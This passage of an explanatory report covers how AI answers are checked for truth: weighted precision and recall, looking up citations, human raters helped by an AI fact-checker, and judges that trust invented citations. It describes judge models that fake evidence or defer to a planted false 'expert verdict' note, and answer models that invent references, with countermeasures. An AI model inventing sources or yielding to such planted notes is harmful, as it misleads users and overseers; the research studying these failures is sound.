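If the number of planets is weighted 8 and each name is weighted 1, the answer that says "nine" scores 8/16, or 50%, and the answer that includes the Moon scores 15/16, or 94%. The choice of 8 is arbitrary, and Wanner and colleagues leave open where such weights should come from.

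### Does strict checking reward vague answers?

Precision alone does reward them. An answer that says only "The solar system has several planets" scores 100%, whatever the weights.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures recall, the share of the expected facts that the answer contains, and gives more weight to important facts. It combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), the formula that Ryu and colleagues used as a training reward. Here are the scores for the planet question, with the same weights for both measures:

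| Answer | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several planets | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight planets, none named | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Nine planets, all eight real ones named | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight planets, with the Moon in place of Venus | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Eight planets, all named correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The vague answer now scores zero, and the short correct one scores higher than the detailed wrong one. Weighting recall but not precision, as *Beyond Precision* does, would raise the wrong answer's score to 64%, nearly as high as the short correct one's. Even its current 50% is high for an answer that gets the question wrong. When a question has one right answer, it seems better to give no credit unless the central claim is correct.

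Measuring recall also requires a list of expected facts, and a good answer can score badly if the list is poor. Wanner and colleagues had a model draw up such lists from documents. For single-answer questions, the original answers contained only 52% of the facts the model had labelled vital.

### Looking things up

The simplest way to check a suspicious reference is to search for its exact title. In the 2023 experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the results of this search agreed almost perfectly with experts, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per search. The search doesn't catch a real title listed with false authors, or a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Catching the first error requires comparing the reference with the full bibliographic record, and catching the second requires reading the paper.

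Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect its own invented papers without a search. They borrowed the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their stories. They asked the model in three separate sessions who wrote a paper, then had it estimate how much the author lists overlapped. They also asked it ten times whether the paper existed.

With GPT-4, asking about a paper's authors gave a real title a higher score than an invented one 87.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking directly whether the paper existed did about as well, at 88.7%. The questions about authors were more useful with weaker models, such as the version of ChatGPT available at the time, and combining both kinds of question worked best.

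This check fails when the model gives the same plausible detail every time. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject a real paper if the model has learned its title but not its authors. Running all the questions cost about 7 cents per title with GPT-4, nearly three times as much as a search, so the check makes most sense for claims that are hard to look up.

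Giving the judge a reliable reference answer, if one exists, works far better than any of these checks. In the solar-cell experiment by Han and colleagues, doing so cut the share of wrong answers that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted from 11.1% to 0.1%. But someone has to establish the right answer first, which is rarely possible for a question a user has just asked. A faulty reference answer may also mislead the judge.

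### People checking with an AI assistant

Someone who opens a cited source can see whether it supports the claim. Li and Aral, and separately Ding and colleagues, measured how citations affect trust, but not whether opening them makes people more accurate. The closest evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), in which people rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models.

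They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as the rating and the share of runs that gave it as the confidence.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people working without it were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

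Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with these difficult sentences. Different groups saw different parts of its work:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

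Showing people everything helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. People also relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict with a confidence score, even without its reasoning. Quotations and search results were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people had this help and several of them voted on each difficult sentence.

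The benefit did not last into a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice and their individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A display that helps beginners may therefore hinder experienced raters.

Human checking is also slow. People in these experiments rated an average of 13 to 25 sentences an hour, so a 30-sentence answer would take one person 1.2 to 2.3 hours.

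### Judges that can gather evidence

A judge model with tools can do much of this checking itself, but it can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested four judges that could inspect files, query databases or run code to check another model's work. One of the five sets of tasks involved checking claims on the open web.

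The researchers added a note to the judge's instructions falsely claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict. This verdict was always the opposite of the one the judge had given without the note. The note contained no evidence, but it overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, but still failed the work because of the expert's supposed verdict.

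Brown and colleagues had other models classify these reversals. For the two Claude judges, 67–75% were "over-trust", where the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion but then deferred to the note. The other two judges more often stopped searching early or made up evidence. The Claude judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict after longer investigations, so asking them to investigate more may not help.

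In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note telling the judge that a fault was present had much more effect than one asking it to check for a fault. Putting the note partway through the record of the work being judged, instead of in the instructions, roughly halved its effect. An answer that says "as experts have confirmed" might sway a judge in a similar way, but probably less strongly.

One extra line of instruction, telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts, reduced the damage to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note then overturned 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%. But the note had also corrected some wrong verdicts, and the instruction cut those corrections from 30% to 12%. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the judge would have been right without the note. If a is that proportion, the instruction saves 13% of the correct verdicts and loses 18% of the possible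 corrections, so it helps overall when

0.13a > 0.18(1 − a)

which is true when a is above about 58%. This assumes that every note contradicts the judge, as in the experiment. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, so many of those lost were probably lucky.

### Warnings, self-review and trained critics

If a judge can't look anything up, a developer can still try to stop it from giving credit for citations. In October 2026, Yin and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on their pairs of a false answer with an invented citation and a true answer without one. They warned the judge about fake citations beforehand, had it review its own verdict for bias afterwards, or had RBD-8B, a separate model trained to detect bias in judges, criticise the verdict. These are the percentages of correct final verdicts:

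| Judge | No help | Warning | Self-review | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |

The warning worked best for all three judges and needed the fewest resources, since it only adds a few sentences to the prompt. Self-review takes extra passes through the model, and the critic also needs its own training data.

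The checks ranked differently for length. On pairs in which the worse answer was longer, self-review raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6% and the trained critic raised it to 89.4%, while a warning did not help (75.4%). The critic's training covered four biases, including length but not citations, confident tone or formatting. It lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons on tone and formatting. Training a critic may therefore work well for a known bias, but a developer can't count on it to handle a new one.

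A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100% in these citation tests, so some of the improvement may come from judges rejecting citations in general. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges already tend to reject a better answer when an invented citation is added to it, and a warning could make this worse.

### Test pairs that differ only in truth

A fair test of a judge needs pairs of answers in which the amount of detail doesn't indicate which one is true. For each question, a researcher could write four answers: a true one and a false one with few details, and a true one and a false one with many. If the two detailed answers have the same length and the same number of names, dates and references, a judge that simply prefers the answer with more details will do no better than chance between them. The same judge will always choose the false answer when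 it has many details and the true one has few.

The falsified answers from Wanner and colleagues come close to this design. They contain 22.3 statements on average, almost exactly as many as the originals, but some edits left clues that the answer was false. One describes Geronimo as a leader "of the Sioux tribe" who belonged to a band "of the Chiricahua Apache". A judge who knew nothing about Geronimo could reject that answer because it contradicts itself.

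Chen and colleagues, who studied claims that go beyond their evidence, found that such clues are common in existing tests. Programs that used only surface features such as length and formatting could reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public collections, while guessing would give about 50%. RewardBench's designers had tried to control for length in their collection, one of the five, by making sure the better answer was never longer than the worse one. As a result, picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

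It is also hard to pad an answer without changing its meaning. When Chen and colleagues had a model lengthen sentences with filler, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim about the evidence. Most annotators thought the meaning had changed in 67% of the first batch of 46 padded sentences. A filter that rejected such phrases cut this to 11%.

They therefore had three people check every edit, and only 342 of 478 were usable. The work is worthwhile because a judge should change its verdict when the truth changes and keep it when only the wording does. Testing only the second is not enough, since a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would pass. However, even well-matched pairs contain planted errors, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

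### Telling raters to punish invented sources

Developers can also change what they ask human raters to reward. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, trained models to answer questions in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions and had three senior scholars compare the results. Their guidelines put factual correctness first and list critical errors that should usually outweigh an answer's other qualities. These include made-up references, quotations, statistics and studies. If both answers contain such an error, the rater can mark both as failures instead of choosing a winner.

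That last option matters for training because if raters have to choose between two invented references, the reward model learns that one of them was good. The rule is easy to write, but raters need time to look up each source, and an invented source that nobody looks up won't be penalized.

Sencar and colleagues did not compare raters who had this strict rule about sources with raters who did not, so its effect is unknown. The scholars agreed about individual answers only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.14). Longer answers were also more likely to win, so the rule did not clearly remove the advantage of length. Longer answers may have won partly because the guidelines value completeness and the tradition calls for explanation.
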